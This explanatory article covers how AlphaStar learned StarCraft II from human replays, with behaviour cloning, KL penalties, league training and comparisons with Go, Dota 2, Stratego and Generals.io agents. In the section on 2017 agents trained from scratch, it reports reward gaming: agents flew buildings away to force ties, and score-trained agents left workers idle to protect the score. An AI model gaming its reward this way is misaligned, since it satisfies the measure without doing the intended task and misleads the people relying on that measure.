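# Human replays in AlphaStar: imitation pretraining and the KL penalty toward human play

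## Background: StarCraft II, imitation, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the top tier of the official online ranking, in the full game. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict what human players did in recorded games, then improved the network through games against other versions of itself. During this second stage, a term in the training objective called the KL penalty penalized the network for departing from the human-like play it had learned in the first stage.

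### The game

In the standard competitive format, two players compete on one map. Each picks one of three races: Terran (humans), Zerg (insect-like aliens) or Protoss (technologically advanced aliens). The races have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. Each player starts with a home base and a dozen workers, according to *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the system's lead developers. Workers mine the resources needed for buildings, which produce more workers, fighting units and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players call the economic and strategic side "macro" and the control of individual units "micro". They have to do both at once because the game runs in real time rather than in turns.

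A player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to send a unit to find out what the opponent is planning, which is called scouting. Choi gives the example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To harass an opponent with Banshees, a player has to scout for missing defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research the invisibility and fly it well, and leaving out any one of these steps is worse than not trying the plan at all.

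A StarCraft II game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, according to the main AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019). *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair et al., 2023), which describes a later DeepMind benchmark built on human recordings, reports an average of 11 minutes, or about 15,000 ticks of the game's internal clock. Keeping only the ticks when a player acted shortens this by a factor of 12, to roughly 1,250 decisions per player.

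At each step, AlphaStar chooses a type of action from several hundred (such as move, attack or build), which of its units should carry it out, where to aim it, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Any subset of units can receive the order and the target can be any cell of a 256 × 256 grid, so there are about 10^26 possible actions at every step. That number depends on the interface as well as the game. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) reports about 10^8 for an earlier interface that imitated pointing and clicking. Many of the 10^26 actions have nearly the same effect, since sending a soldier one grid cell further left is rarely a different plan, but a learner can still try only a tiny fraction of them.

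### Replays, build orders and ratings

A replay is a recorded game from which researchers can reconstruct what each player could see at every moment and what that player did next. One replay gives two sequences to learn from, one for each player, and Mathieu and colleagues note that each comes with the result and both players' skill ratings. Blizzard Entertainment, the maker of StarCraft, has released about 20 million anonymised games from its online ladder. Replays don't record what the players were thinking, so researchers can only infer their plans from their actions.

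A player's build order, the sequence in which they construct their first buildings and units, is the most compact record of their plan. A Terran player who builds barracks early and keeps training soldiers there is preparing to attack soon, while one who builds a second base first accepts a weaker army for some minutes in return for a larger income. In AlphaStar, the build order of a human game consists of the first 20 buildings and units constructed.

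Blizzard rates human players by MMR, short for matchmaking rating, which the ladder uses to pair people of similar skill. It runs from roughly 0 to 7,000. Only the difference between two ratings matters for predicting a result, and Vinyals and colleagues give Blizzard's model in approximate form:

P(player 1 wins) ≈ Φ((r₁ − r₂) / 568)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The stronger player wins about 64% of games with a gap of 200 points, 84% with a gap of 568, and 96% with a gap of 1,000. A rating of 3,500 puts a player in the top 22%. The professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch averaged 6,336 over the 200 matches that DeepMind used to check its calculations.

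For tests between its own agents DeepMind used Elo, the rating system familiar from chess. Elo differences also predict win probabilities, but AlphaStar's numbers need some care. The formula in the paper is

P(player 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400))

and by this formula a 400-point lead means winning about 73% of games. The usual chess formula has 10 in place of e, which would make it 91%. The paper also offers a normal approximation to its own formula, and that gives 84%. It seems safest to read AlphaStar's Elo figures as a ranking with rough distances. The zero point is arbitrary too. On the scale for the main training run, zero is the Elite bot, a strong scripted opponent built into the game. On the scale for the smaller experiments, zero is a bot that never acts, and the Elite bot stands at 603.

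### Policies and how to train them

A policy gives a probability to each possible action in a situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. In AlphaStar the policy is a neural network, and s covers everything the agent has observed and done so far in the game. For example, if a Terran agent can afford only one purchase, its policy might give probability 0.9 to training a worker and 0.1 to building a barracks, and the agent picks between them at random with those probabilities.

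Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the actions humans took. The training program takes a moment from a replay, gives the network what the player could see, and compares the network's action probabilities with what the player did. If the player built a barracks, the program adjusts the network so that "build a barracks" becomes a little more probable in similar situations. A loser's actions count as much as a winner's unless somebody filters the data, and the policy learns human mistakes along with human skill. It also learns only about situations that humans got into. After an odd mistake, a cloned policy can reach a position unlike any in the replays, where it has little data to support its predictions.

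Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward. AlphaStar's main reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only when the game ends. Training also involves estimating the reward the agent can expect from its current position. If the position looks even, so that the expected reward is 0, and the agent attacks and goes on to win, the result is better than expected, and training makes the actions it took along the way more probable. Some of those actions were useless or harmful, but their effects tend to average out over many games.

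The two methods are closer than they sound. In their basic forms, both change the network along the gradient of a log-probability:

- Behaviour cloning: ∇ log π(human's action | s)
- Reinforcement learning: (reward − expected reward) × ∇ log π(agent's own action | s)

The two methods differ in whose action appears in the formula and in the weight in front of it. Cloning can make an action more likely because a human took it, even if the agent never has, while reinforcement learning can only do this for actions the agent has tried.

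In a two-player game, the learner also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the agent itself or an earlier copy of it, so the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. But such training can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. In StarCraft, an agent might learn to attack early, its successor might learn to defend against early attacks, and a later version that no longer meets such attacks might forget the defence.

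DeepMind's remedy was the league, a growing pool of current and past agents that served as training opponents. Twelve agents trained at the same time, and the training program regularly added a frozen copy of each to the pool, which grew to almost 900 players. Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every opponent. The other nine were exploiters. Three of these trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. From time to time the training program reset exploiters, but never main agents, to the network that had only imitated humans.

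### KL divergence

Both stages of AlphaStar's training need a number for how far one set of action probabilities is from another. That number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

To compute the KL divergence of P from Q, one divides each action's probability under P by its probability under Q, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the probabilities in P as weights. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

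Take the Terran agent with one purchase to make. Suppose that humans in its position train a worker 90% of the time and build a barracks 10% of the time, while the agent's policy is split evenly. With the human distribution first,

KL(human ‖ policy) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

With the policy first,

KL(policy ‖ human) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

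The distributions are the same and the answers differ, because the distribution in first place decides how much each action counts. More lopsided probabilities widen the gap:

| Human: worker / barracks | Policy: worker / barracks | KL(human ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ human) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.614 | 0.637 |

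In the middle row, the policy often does something humans almost never do, and the policy-first order gives the larger number. In the bottom row, the policy has nearly stopped doing something humans do half the time, and the human-first order gives the larger number. So a penalty with the human distribution first mainly discourages dropping human options, while a penalty with the policy first mainly discourages adding options that humans avoid.

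In behaviour cloning there is a complication, since nobody knows the human probabilities. A replay shows a single action, the one the player took. The way round this is to treat that observation as a distribution P with probability 1 on the observed action a* and 0 on everything else. All terms with P(a) = 0 vanish from the sum, and what remains is

KL(P ‖ π) = 1 × ln( 1 / π(a* | s) ) = −ln π(a* | s)

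Minimising the KL divergence to a single observed action is therefore the same as minimising the negative log-probability of that action. If the policy gave the player's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 nats. At 0.5 it is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. The two distributions cannot be swapped here, because the reverse divergence is infinite whenever the policy gives any probability to an action the player did not take.

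This is why two descriptions of AlphaStar's imitation stage agree even though they look different. Vinyals and colleagues write that they computed the KL divergence between human actions and the policy's outputs. Mathieu and colleagues write the loss as a negative log-probability and state that this procedure produced AlphaStar's imitation-only agent. The loss also works for actions with several parts, because the losses for each part can be added up.

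A policy trained on single actions also learns the human mixture once there are enough of them. If 100 replays pass through the same situation, and 90 players train a worker while 10 build a barracks, a policy that gives each action a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 nats. The lowest possible average is 0.325 nats, which a policy reaches by giving exactly 0.9 to the worker and 0.1 to the barracks. The difference is 0.368 nats, the KL(human ‖ policy) from the worked example. A policy that always trained a worker would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to the barracks that 10 players built. Cloning therefore trains a policy to make rare human choices about as often as humans do, at least where there is enough data to show how often that is.

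### From imitation to Grandmaster

DeepMind first trained one supervised agent for each race purely by imitation, using 971,000 human replays. Every agent in the league started as a copy of the supervised agent for its race, and reinforcement learning then ran for 44 days. The main agents earned reward for winning and could earn more by following build orders sampled from human games. A KL penalty grew as an agent's action probabilities moved away from those of the supervised agent. DeepMind then entered the three main agents under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, Blizzard's official matchmaking service. Vinyals and colleagues reported in October 2019 that the agents reached 6,275 MMR with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which is Grandmaster level for all three races and above 99.8% of ranked players. Because the accounts were anonymous, most opponents did not know they were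 playing an AI, so these ratings are weak evidence of how the agents would have performed against someone who played them repeatedly to find a weakness.

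## 2017 to January 2019: why learning from scratch failed, and the first agents trained on replays

DeepMind first tried StarCraft II without human data. In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard released tools that let a program play the game. Vinyals and colleagues also published results for initial reinforcement learning agents, which started from random networks. The agents played Terran against the easiest of the ten built-in opponents, and none learned to win.

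The researchers tried three network designs and ran each 100 times with different training settings. Each run lasted 600 million decisions, at about three per second of game time. A game with no winner after 30 minutes counted as a tie. Some agents were rewarded only for the game's result, using the same reward that AlphaStar later used. Others were rewarded for changes in the "Blizzard score", a running total of a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings.

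Both the win/loss agents and the agents trained on the score learned to do something easier than winning. Terran players can lift and fly buildings, and a player who still has a building hasn't lost. The most successful win/loss agent learned to move its buildings out of the enemy's reach, which often turned a loss into a tie. Most of the agents trained on the score left their starting workers mining and built nothing. This fits how the game computes the score. Buying a soldier moves value from "resources" to "units" without changing the total, while taking a worker off the minerals reduces income immediately. Extra workers would have raised the score, but only after the agent had bought them and sent them to mine.

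One of the seven mini-games in the same paper, BuildMarines, shows the difficulty on a small scale. The agent has to train workers, build supply depots and barracks, and then train marines, the basic soldiers. It earns reward only for the marines, and the designers removed every action it doesn't need. The best trained agent averaged 6 marines per episode, and a novice human averaged 138. The best of many untrained random networks scored 8, so reinforcement learning did no better than luck here. In a mini-game that only required walking to a marked spot, the agents matched the novice.

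### The first policies trained on replays

Researchers had already trained models on replays of the original StarCraft, mostly to predict a player's strategy or next purchases. In *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, Justesen and Risi (2017) wrote that nobody had yet shown that predicting strategy helps a program play the game. Vinyals and colleagues instead trained networks to predict players' basic actions, so that the networks could play.

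The training data was 800,000 ranked games, with none filtered out. The players ranged from casual to professional, with an average rating of 3,789 MMR. Fewer than 1% of the replays came from the Master league, the tier below Grandmaster. The network was given a single moment of a game, with no memory of earlier ones, and had to predict both the winner and the player's next action.

The trained network predicted the winner correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but did no better than guessing in the first two minutes. It picked the right type of action in 38% of cases and had the right one among its top five in about 88%. An untrained network scored 4% and 30%. The 38% is hard to interpret because the untrained network is a weak baseline and moving the camera alone makes up 43% of all human actions in these replays. The 38% and 43% aren't directly comparable, though, because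 the test also included moments when the player did nothing. Predicting where on the screen the player clicked was much harder, and the best network got 10.5% of those right.

Vinyals and colleagues then let the policy play and measured what it built rather than whether it won. The more replay data it had trained on, the more often it built an army. It did better in the full game, with every action available, than all the reinforcement learning agents from BuildMarines did with a much smaller set of actions. They suggested starting from imitation and then improving the policy by reinforcement learning on the game's outcome, as AlphaStar later did.

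### Why trial and error misses whole strategies

In the main AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues explain the need for human data using the example of an agent that has learned to build ground units and control them well. Air units might serve it better, but the first time it builds some, it will fly them badly, and it will have spent resources that could have gone to ground units it knows how to use. It loses more often, so training makes it less likely to build air units. The agent would have to carry out a long and precise series of actions, from constructing the right buildings to flying the units competently, before it saw any benefit. The plan to harass an opponent with invisible Banshees has the same structure, and Choi concludes that an agent can only discover such a plan all at once.

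Some arithmetic helps separate two difficulties. If a plan needs n steps and the agent takes each correct step by chance with probability p, it completes the plan with probability pⁿ. The table gives the average number of games the agent needs to complete the plan once, at one attempt per game.

| Steps in the plan | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.7 | 32 | 100,000 |
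| 10 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 8.2 | about 1 million | 10²⁰ |

DeepMind reported in January 2019 that each agent in its first league experienced up to 200 years of play, or about 10 million ten-minute games. Over that many games, an agent would complete the 20-step plan about ten times at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.1 it would almost certainly never complete even the 10-step plan. The real odds are better, because a player can do many things in a different order or a few seconds late, and gets more than one chance per game. But the probability still falls exponentially with the length of the plan.

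The second difficulty is that half-finished plans do harm. Take some invented numbers: an agent wins 50% of its games with ground units, 70% with a complete air plan, and 40% if it starts the air plan and botches it. If it completes the plan with probability q once it has started, starting pays only when

0.7q + 0.4(1 − q) > 0.5, which means q > 1/3

Nine steps remain after the first, and the agent must get each of them right about 89% of the time for the first step to be worth taking. Below that level, taking the first step loses games, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer, and the agent gets even less practice at the other nine.

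Imitation helps with both. Suppose human players open with the air plan in 5% of games, and a policy cloned from them takes that first step equally often and then takes each of the next nine steps correctly with probability 0.9. It completes 39% of the plans it starts, or about one in every 52 games. Because 39% is above the threshold, reinforcement learning will now strengthen the first step instead of removing it.

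Rewarding each step separately would also help. If an agent with p = 0.1 can learn the ten steps one at a time and retain each one, it needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in total, instead of ten billion. Several of the systems that learned without human games used some version of this method.

### StarCraft II with hand-written actions

In 2018 Tencent showed that an agent could learn to win full games of StarCraft II without replays and with only a win/loss reward, if people first wrote scripts that left it fewer decisions to make. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun et al., 2018) defines 165 "macro actions" for the Zerg race. When the agent chooses "build a Roach Warren", a script checks the prerequisites, picks a worker and finds a valid place. Other scripts handle the fighting. The agent chooses one macro action about every two seconds, so a game takes 300 to 1,200 decisions.

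With these actions, even a policy that chose at random scored 13% against the weakest built-in opponent, counting ties as half, so wins were within reach from the start. The strongest opponent was a bot that cheats by seeing the whole map and collecting extra resources. After a day or two of training on one graphics processor and 3,840 CPUs, the version that did better against this bot won 81% of its games against it and 90% against the Elite bot.

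It did much worse against people. In an informal test, it won 2 of 11 games against players in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, which are good amateur levels. It tended to attack early with Zerglings, which are small, cheap fighting units, and it lost consistently once a player noticed this. Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to the narrow range of opponents it trained against and to exploration too shallow to find advanced units, which require a long chain of buildings. The second explanation closely matches the air-unit argument, and here it applies to an agent that otherwise learned well.

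### Would such strategies work against people?

Vinyals and colleagues' second reason for using human data was that the strategies an agent discovers by playing itself may not work against humans. Choi makes the same point. If an agent stops facing early attacks in self-play, for example, it may have no defence when a person tries one.

Game theory limits this argument. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average against any opponent, human or not, provided the game is symmetric or results are averaged over both sides. An agent close enough to equilibrium therefore wouldn't need to know how people play. The argument does apply to agents still far from equilibrium, which in StarCraft II probably means all of them. The Tencent agent is an example of the problem, but it trained against scripted bots, so it is only weak evidence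 of what self-play would have produced.

### Games that programs learned without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017 in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, is the best-known system to have learned from self-play alone. It started from random moves and became stronger than the versions of AlphaGo that had learned from human games. Go differs from StarCraft II in ways that help a program learn from scratch. Both players see the whole board, and even a game of random moves ends with a result that can serve as a reward. The program can also look ahead by simulating moves with the exact rules, and it learns from the results. Choi notes that such search doesn't transfer easily to StarCraft.

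Dota 2 is a closer comparison. In this video game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained for ten months, mostly against its current self and partly against older versions. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, more than in StarCraft II, and an average step has 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

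OpenAI Five learned without replays but still relied on human knowledge. Its designers chose rewards for more than twenty kinds of event, including collecting gold, gaining experience and destroying towers. Winning had a weight of 5 and destroying a barracks, an important enemy building, had a weight of 6, though all the weights except the one for winning shrank as the game went on. The agent also received a small penalty for each second its character spent in the wrong part of the map. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and in what order, which abilities to improve, and how to use the courier that delivers purchases. The agents played with only 17 of the 117 available characters.

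The purchase scripts matter most for a comparison with AlphaStar. The order of item purchases in Dota 2 is roughly equivalent to a build order in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five never had to discover one. During training, its designers varied the scripts by removing some items and adding others that players commonly bought in human games. Adding these items was the system's only use of human data. The designers also saw the exploration problem directly. When they gave the agent control of an action that a script had been performing, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use that action, so it never found the few situations where the action was useful.

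However, Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone, and it still learned to beat a scripted bot consistently, though it needed much more training and played the early game poorly. So the extra rewards weren't essential for learning to play at a basic level. The agent otherwise kept the standard run's settings, including the scripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have learned without them.

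The results in Stratego are harder to dismiss. Each player in this board game secretly arranges 40 pieces, so a program has to reason about more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play and in 2022 ranked third on the online platform Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which also learned from scratch and cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

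Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. This is good evidence against any general claim that strategies found without humans fail against humans. Ataraxos had a simulator that ran millions of moves per second, and all its pieces were on the board from the start.

Ataraxos and DeepNash use a KL penalty to stop their strategies from cycling, and no human data goes into it. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) explains that such programs penalise departures from a reference strategy, called a magnet. To reach an equilibrium, the designers either let the magnet slowly follow the program's own strategy or weaken the penalty over time.

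In 2026 a program also learned a real-time strategy game this way. In Generals.io, players spread armies over a grid, see only nearby squares, and try to capture the enemy's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

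Training directly on the normal game didn't work, though, because a random policy almost never finds the enemy base. The researchers first placed the bases two to six squares apart, then widened the gap to the normal distance over five stages, moving to the next stage whenever the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random opponent. This shortens the plan the agent has to find by luck, much like rewarding one step at a time.

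An earlier Generals.io agent had learned from expert replays and received extra rewards for progress. The new agent beat it 22–1, and the only loss came from a connection failure. Straka and colleagues also found that extra rewards gave an agent a lead of 150 Elo after one day of training and 90 after two. So human help seems to have shortened training in this game without raising the level an agent could eventually reach.

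| System | Size of the task | What took the place of human games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | about 150 moves, 250 options each | look-ahead search with exact rules |
| OpenAI Five | about 20,000 decisions, 8,000 to 80,000 options each | designed rewards, scripted purchases |
| Ataraxos | 40 pieces a side, over 10³³ arrangements | very fast simulator |
| Generals.io agent | about 730 turns, up to 4,761 options each | short starting distances, very fast simulator |
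| Tencent's StarCraft II agent | 300 to 1,200 decisions, at most 165 options each | hand-written macro actions |
| AlphaStar | roughly 1,250 decisions, 10²⁶ options each | nothing: it used human games |

A StarCraft II player has to unlock most of the game, which is probably a more important difference from the other games than the number of options. Go, Stratego and Generals.io have no technology to research, and scripts handled the equivalent steps for the Dota 2 and Tencent agents. The number of options also matters, but many of AlphaStar's 10²⁶ actions are nearly equivalent. The number of decisions doesn't set StarCraft II apart, since a Dota 2 game has far more.

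The Generals.io simulator is also faster. It runs over 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor, while the 2017 StarCraft II tools ran at 200 to 700 game steps per second on one processor thread. Each Generals.io turn also covers more game time than a StarCraft II step.

The evidence suggests that simple exploration wasn't enough to learn StarCraft II at the scale anybody had tried, and that each successful alternative relied on something StarCraft II lacked or on knowledge that people had written in by hand. This doesn't prove that learning the game from scratch is impossible. DeepMind tested an AlphaStar variant without human data, which reached only 149 Elo, but the training run was much smaller than the final system's. The result might be different with a far faster simulator or a good series of easier starting positions.

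Human games can also help an agent explore without giving it actions to copy. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes an agent for the single-player card game Slay the Spire 2. For part of its training, the agent started from positions human players had reached and played on with its own policy. The designers favoured fights with cards the agent had rarely played recently, and they removed the human data once the agent was strong. The final agent was not significantly stronger than one trained without human data, but it used a wider range of strategies.

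### Later StarCraft II agents

Since then, no full-game StarCraft II agent appears to have reached strong human level by reinforcement learning from scratch. Recent work has mostly turned to language models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes a text interface for language-model agents that leaves out control of individual units. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) presents a language model that gives orders such as "Build a Barracks" and improves by training on its own games. Both start from models already trained on a great deal of human writing, so neither tests learning from scratch.

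The strongest recent result without replays comes from programs written by AI coding agents, not from reinforcement learning. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gave the agents a description of StarCraft II, access to its raw interface and an empty file, and let them write and test a program that plays the game by itself. The programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 out of 16 games against the Elite bot, and 16, 5 and 12 against the strongest cheating bot.

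These programs are still specialised. The ones developed against the Elite bot won at most one game in six against a harder opponent. Huang and Xiao tested them only against built-in bots, which follow fairly narrow strategies. The coding agents could also reason about the game and probably already knew a good deal about it, so they didn't need to discover by chance that soldiers require barracks. This avoids the exploration problem by using human knowledge from text instead of replays.

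### The imitation agent of January 2019

The imitation network in the first public version of AlphaStar, from January 2019, received a list of units and their properties instead of a picture of the screen. Unlike the 2017 policies, it also had a memory of earlier events in the game. It beat the Elite bot in 95% of games.

DeepMind's announcement puts the level at "around gold", the third-lowest of StarCraft II's seven leagues, but the wording could refer to the Elite bot rather than the agent. The difference could be large, since Blizzard's rating formula puts a player who wins 95% of games about 930 points above the opponent. Results against a bot are an imprecise guide to a rating against people, however. A chart in the same announcement puts the first imitation agents at around 3,000 MMR. On any of these readings, the agent played like the ordinary amateurs it copied, roughly as one would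 expect.

After reinforcement learning, AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either of the two professionals it faced. DeepMind attributes this partly to the fact that training began with human replays. In some short bursts, however, AlphaStar acted faster than either professional.

From this starting point, DeepMind ran a 14-day league whose agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. Its agents beat the professionals TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. By October DeepMind had a considerably stronger imitation agent, which averaged 3,699 MMR across all three races before any reinforcement learning.

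## Training on 971,000 replays in 2019, and how strong the result was

Vinyals and colleagues describe the main goal of the imitation stage as a diverse policy rather than the strongest possible one, because the supervised agents served as both the league's starting point and the reference for the KL penalty. This helps explain some of their choices, such as copying hundreds of thousands of games by fairly good amateurs.

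### The replays and the loss

DeepMind used 971,000 replays from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of the game, all by players rated above 3,500 MMR. Each replay gives two sequences of decisions, one per player, for a total of about 1.9 million. DeepMind trained one network per race.

The networks received a list of up to 512 units with their properties, a coarse map of 128 × 128 cells, and facts such as the player's resources. They saw full details only inside a camera view, which they had to move as a human player does. A Protoss network trained with this restriction beat the Elite bot in 87% of games, compared with 96% for one trained without it.

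The design of the network mattered even more. DeepMind chose the network's components by testing how well they worked in imitation learning. A simple baseline network won 7% of its games against the Elite bot, while the full design won 87%. The full network has 139 million weights but needs only 55 million of them to play.

Besides its type, delay, units and target, each action has two minor settings, for queueing it behind earlier ones and for repeating it. The policy chooses these parts one at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it. This is necessary because a worker can build a barracks and a soldier can't. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

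π(action | s) = π(type | s) × π(delay | s, type) × π(units | s, type, delay) × …

The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of the losses for the parts, as in this example with invented probabilities:

| Part | What the player did | Policy's probability | Loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type | build a barracks | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| Delay | act again after 0.4 seconds | 0.2 | 1.609 |
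| Units | one particular worker | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Target | one particular grid cell | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Whole action | | 0.006 | 5.116 |

The policy in this example predicts the player's plan quite well, and most of its loss comes from the exact timing and location. A policy can therefore reduce its loss a lot by predicting details that hardly affect who wins, so a low total loss doesn't necessarily mean good strategy.

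Because the policy chooses the delay in advance, it can react late to a surprise. The final AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average and occasionally several seconds.

DeepMind adjusted the weights with Adam, a standard method that scales each weight's changes according to its recent gradients. It also used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to discourage the network from memorising particular games. DeepMind also gave the network the strategy statistic z of the game it was copying, but set z to zero in a random 10% of cases.

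In their 2023 benchmark, Mathieu and colleagues used a version of this procedure in which each update averaged the gradients from 32,768 moments. Training went through 10 billion moments in total, or about 305,000 updates, and used each recorded decision roughly three times. With the total amount of training fixed, larger batches raised the win rate against the Elite bot (called "very_hard" in the programming interface) from 70% with batches of 8,192 to 79% with 16,384 and 84% with 32,768.

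### Fine-tuning on the best players

After the main training, DeepMind continued training the networks on 16,000 games, using only winners rated above 6,200 MMR, which is close to professional level. When both sides played Protoss, the win rate against the Elite bot rose from 87% to 96%.

By then the Elite bot was too weak to measure further progress well. Mathieu and colleagues later tested DeepMind's 2019 agents on all three races and ten maps, against the bot and six of their own agents. They calculated Elo ratings with the standard chess formula and set the bot's rating at 1,000.

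| Imitation agent from 2019 | Elo | Win rate against the Elite bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network for all races | 1,171 | 75% |
| One network per race | 1,280 | 82% |
| One network per race, fine-tuned | 1,545 | 94% |

Fine-tuning added 265 Elo points, more than twice the gain from giving each race its own network. By the Elo formula, the fine-tuned agents would beat agents without fine-tuning about 82% of the time.

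### The online test

DeepMind then tested the fine-tuned agents against people on Battle.net. Each agent started on a new, unrated account and played 30 games, with z set to zero so that it chose its own strategy. The Terran agent reached 3,947 MMR, the Protoss 3,607 and the Zerg 3,544. The average was 3,699, above 84% of ranked players.

Thirty games give only a rough estimate of a rating. If every opponent had been equally strong, Blizzard's rating formula would imply a standard error of about 130 points for each race and 75 for the average of the three. The true errors are probably larger, because a new account meets some badly matched opponents before its rating settles. Terran may well have been the strongest race, but the difference between Protoss and Zerg is too small to show which was stronger.

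On average, the agents were 199 points above the training data's floor of 3,500 MMR, which corresponds to winning 64% of games against a player exactly at the floor. The Zerg agent was only 44 points above it, well within the margin of error. About 22% of players are above 3,500 and about 16% are above 3,699, so roughly three quarters of the people the agents had copied were better than the agents. The agents were much weaker still than the players in the fine-tuning data. By Blizzard's formula, a player at 3,699 would practically never beat one at 6,200.

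Imitation produced an agent that was competent but clearly weaker than the typical player it learned from. Superhuman speed doesn't seem to have helped it. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and when DeepMind had the supervised agent play against itself with and without this limit, the limit made no difference.

### Why many researchers expected imitation to fail

Even this level surprised some researchers. Alex Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, from February 2019, discussed the weaker agent DeepMind had shown the month before. Irpan hadn't expected imitation to work at all in a game this long, and had assumed it would take more human games than Blizzard could provide.

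The worry was compounding error. A small mistake takes a cloned policy to a position with less human data, so its next action is a bit worse and leads somewhere even less familiar. Eventually it reaches a situation no human ever got into, and its actions make no sense.

A simple model shows why length matters so much. Suppose the policy makes a serious mistake with probability ε at each of the game's T decisions and never recovers. A mistake at decision t spoils the T − t decisions that remain, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is at most

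ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2

This is the worst case that Irpan describes, where the total grows with the square of the game's length. If the policy instead recovers after k decisions, each mistake affects only k decisions, and the total is about εTk, which grows in proportion to the game's length. The table shows both cases at one mistake per thousand decisions, for a game about as long as Go and for one with AlphaStar's roughly 1,250 decisions.

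| Decisions in the game | Spoiled if the policy never recovers | Spoiled if it recovers after 10 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 19 | 2 |
| 1,250 | 537 | about 12 |

The 537 is lower than the 781 given by εT²/2 because each game can go wrong only once. Even so, the longer game has about six times as many decisions and 28 times as many spoiled ones. Whether imitation works depends mostly on whether the policy can recover from its mistakes.

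### Possible reasons it worked

Irpan guessed that AlphaStar learned from the replays themselves how to recover from mistakes. The standard remedy for compounding error is DAgger, in which the learner plays, an expert labels the positions it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on these too. DeepMind couldn't ask ladder players what they would have done in AlphaStar's positions. But DAgger changes only the training data, and a very large collection of games by players of different skill already contains many positions that follow a mistake. Irpan had seen something similar in robot grasping, where adding a little random noise to the robot's movements during data collection led to much better policies.

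This is plausible for StarCraft II. Human players often lose workers, forget to build things and walk into ambushes, and the replays show what they did next. Many mistakes also do little harm, since a player who sends a soldier to the wrong place can call it back a second later. But nobody has directly tested how much of AlphaStar's ability to recover from mistakes came from the human mistakes in its training data.

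Theory published since then makes the worst case look less threatening. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the classic limit on how much a cloned policy can lose is

loss in total reward ≲ R × T × (error rate per decision)

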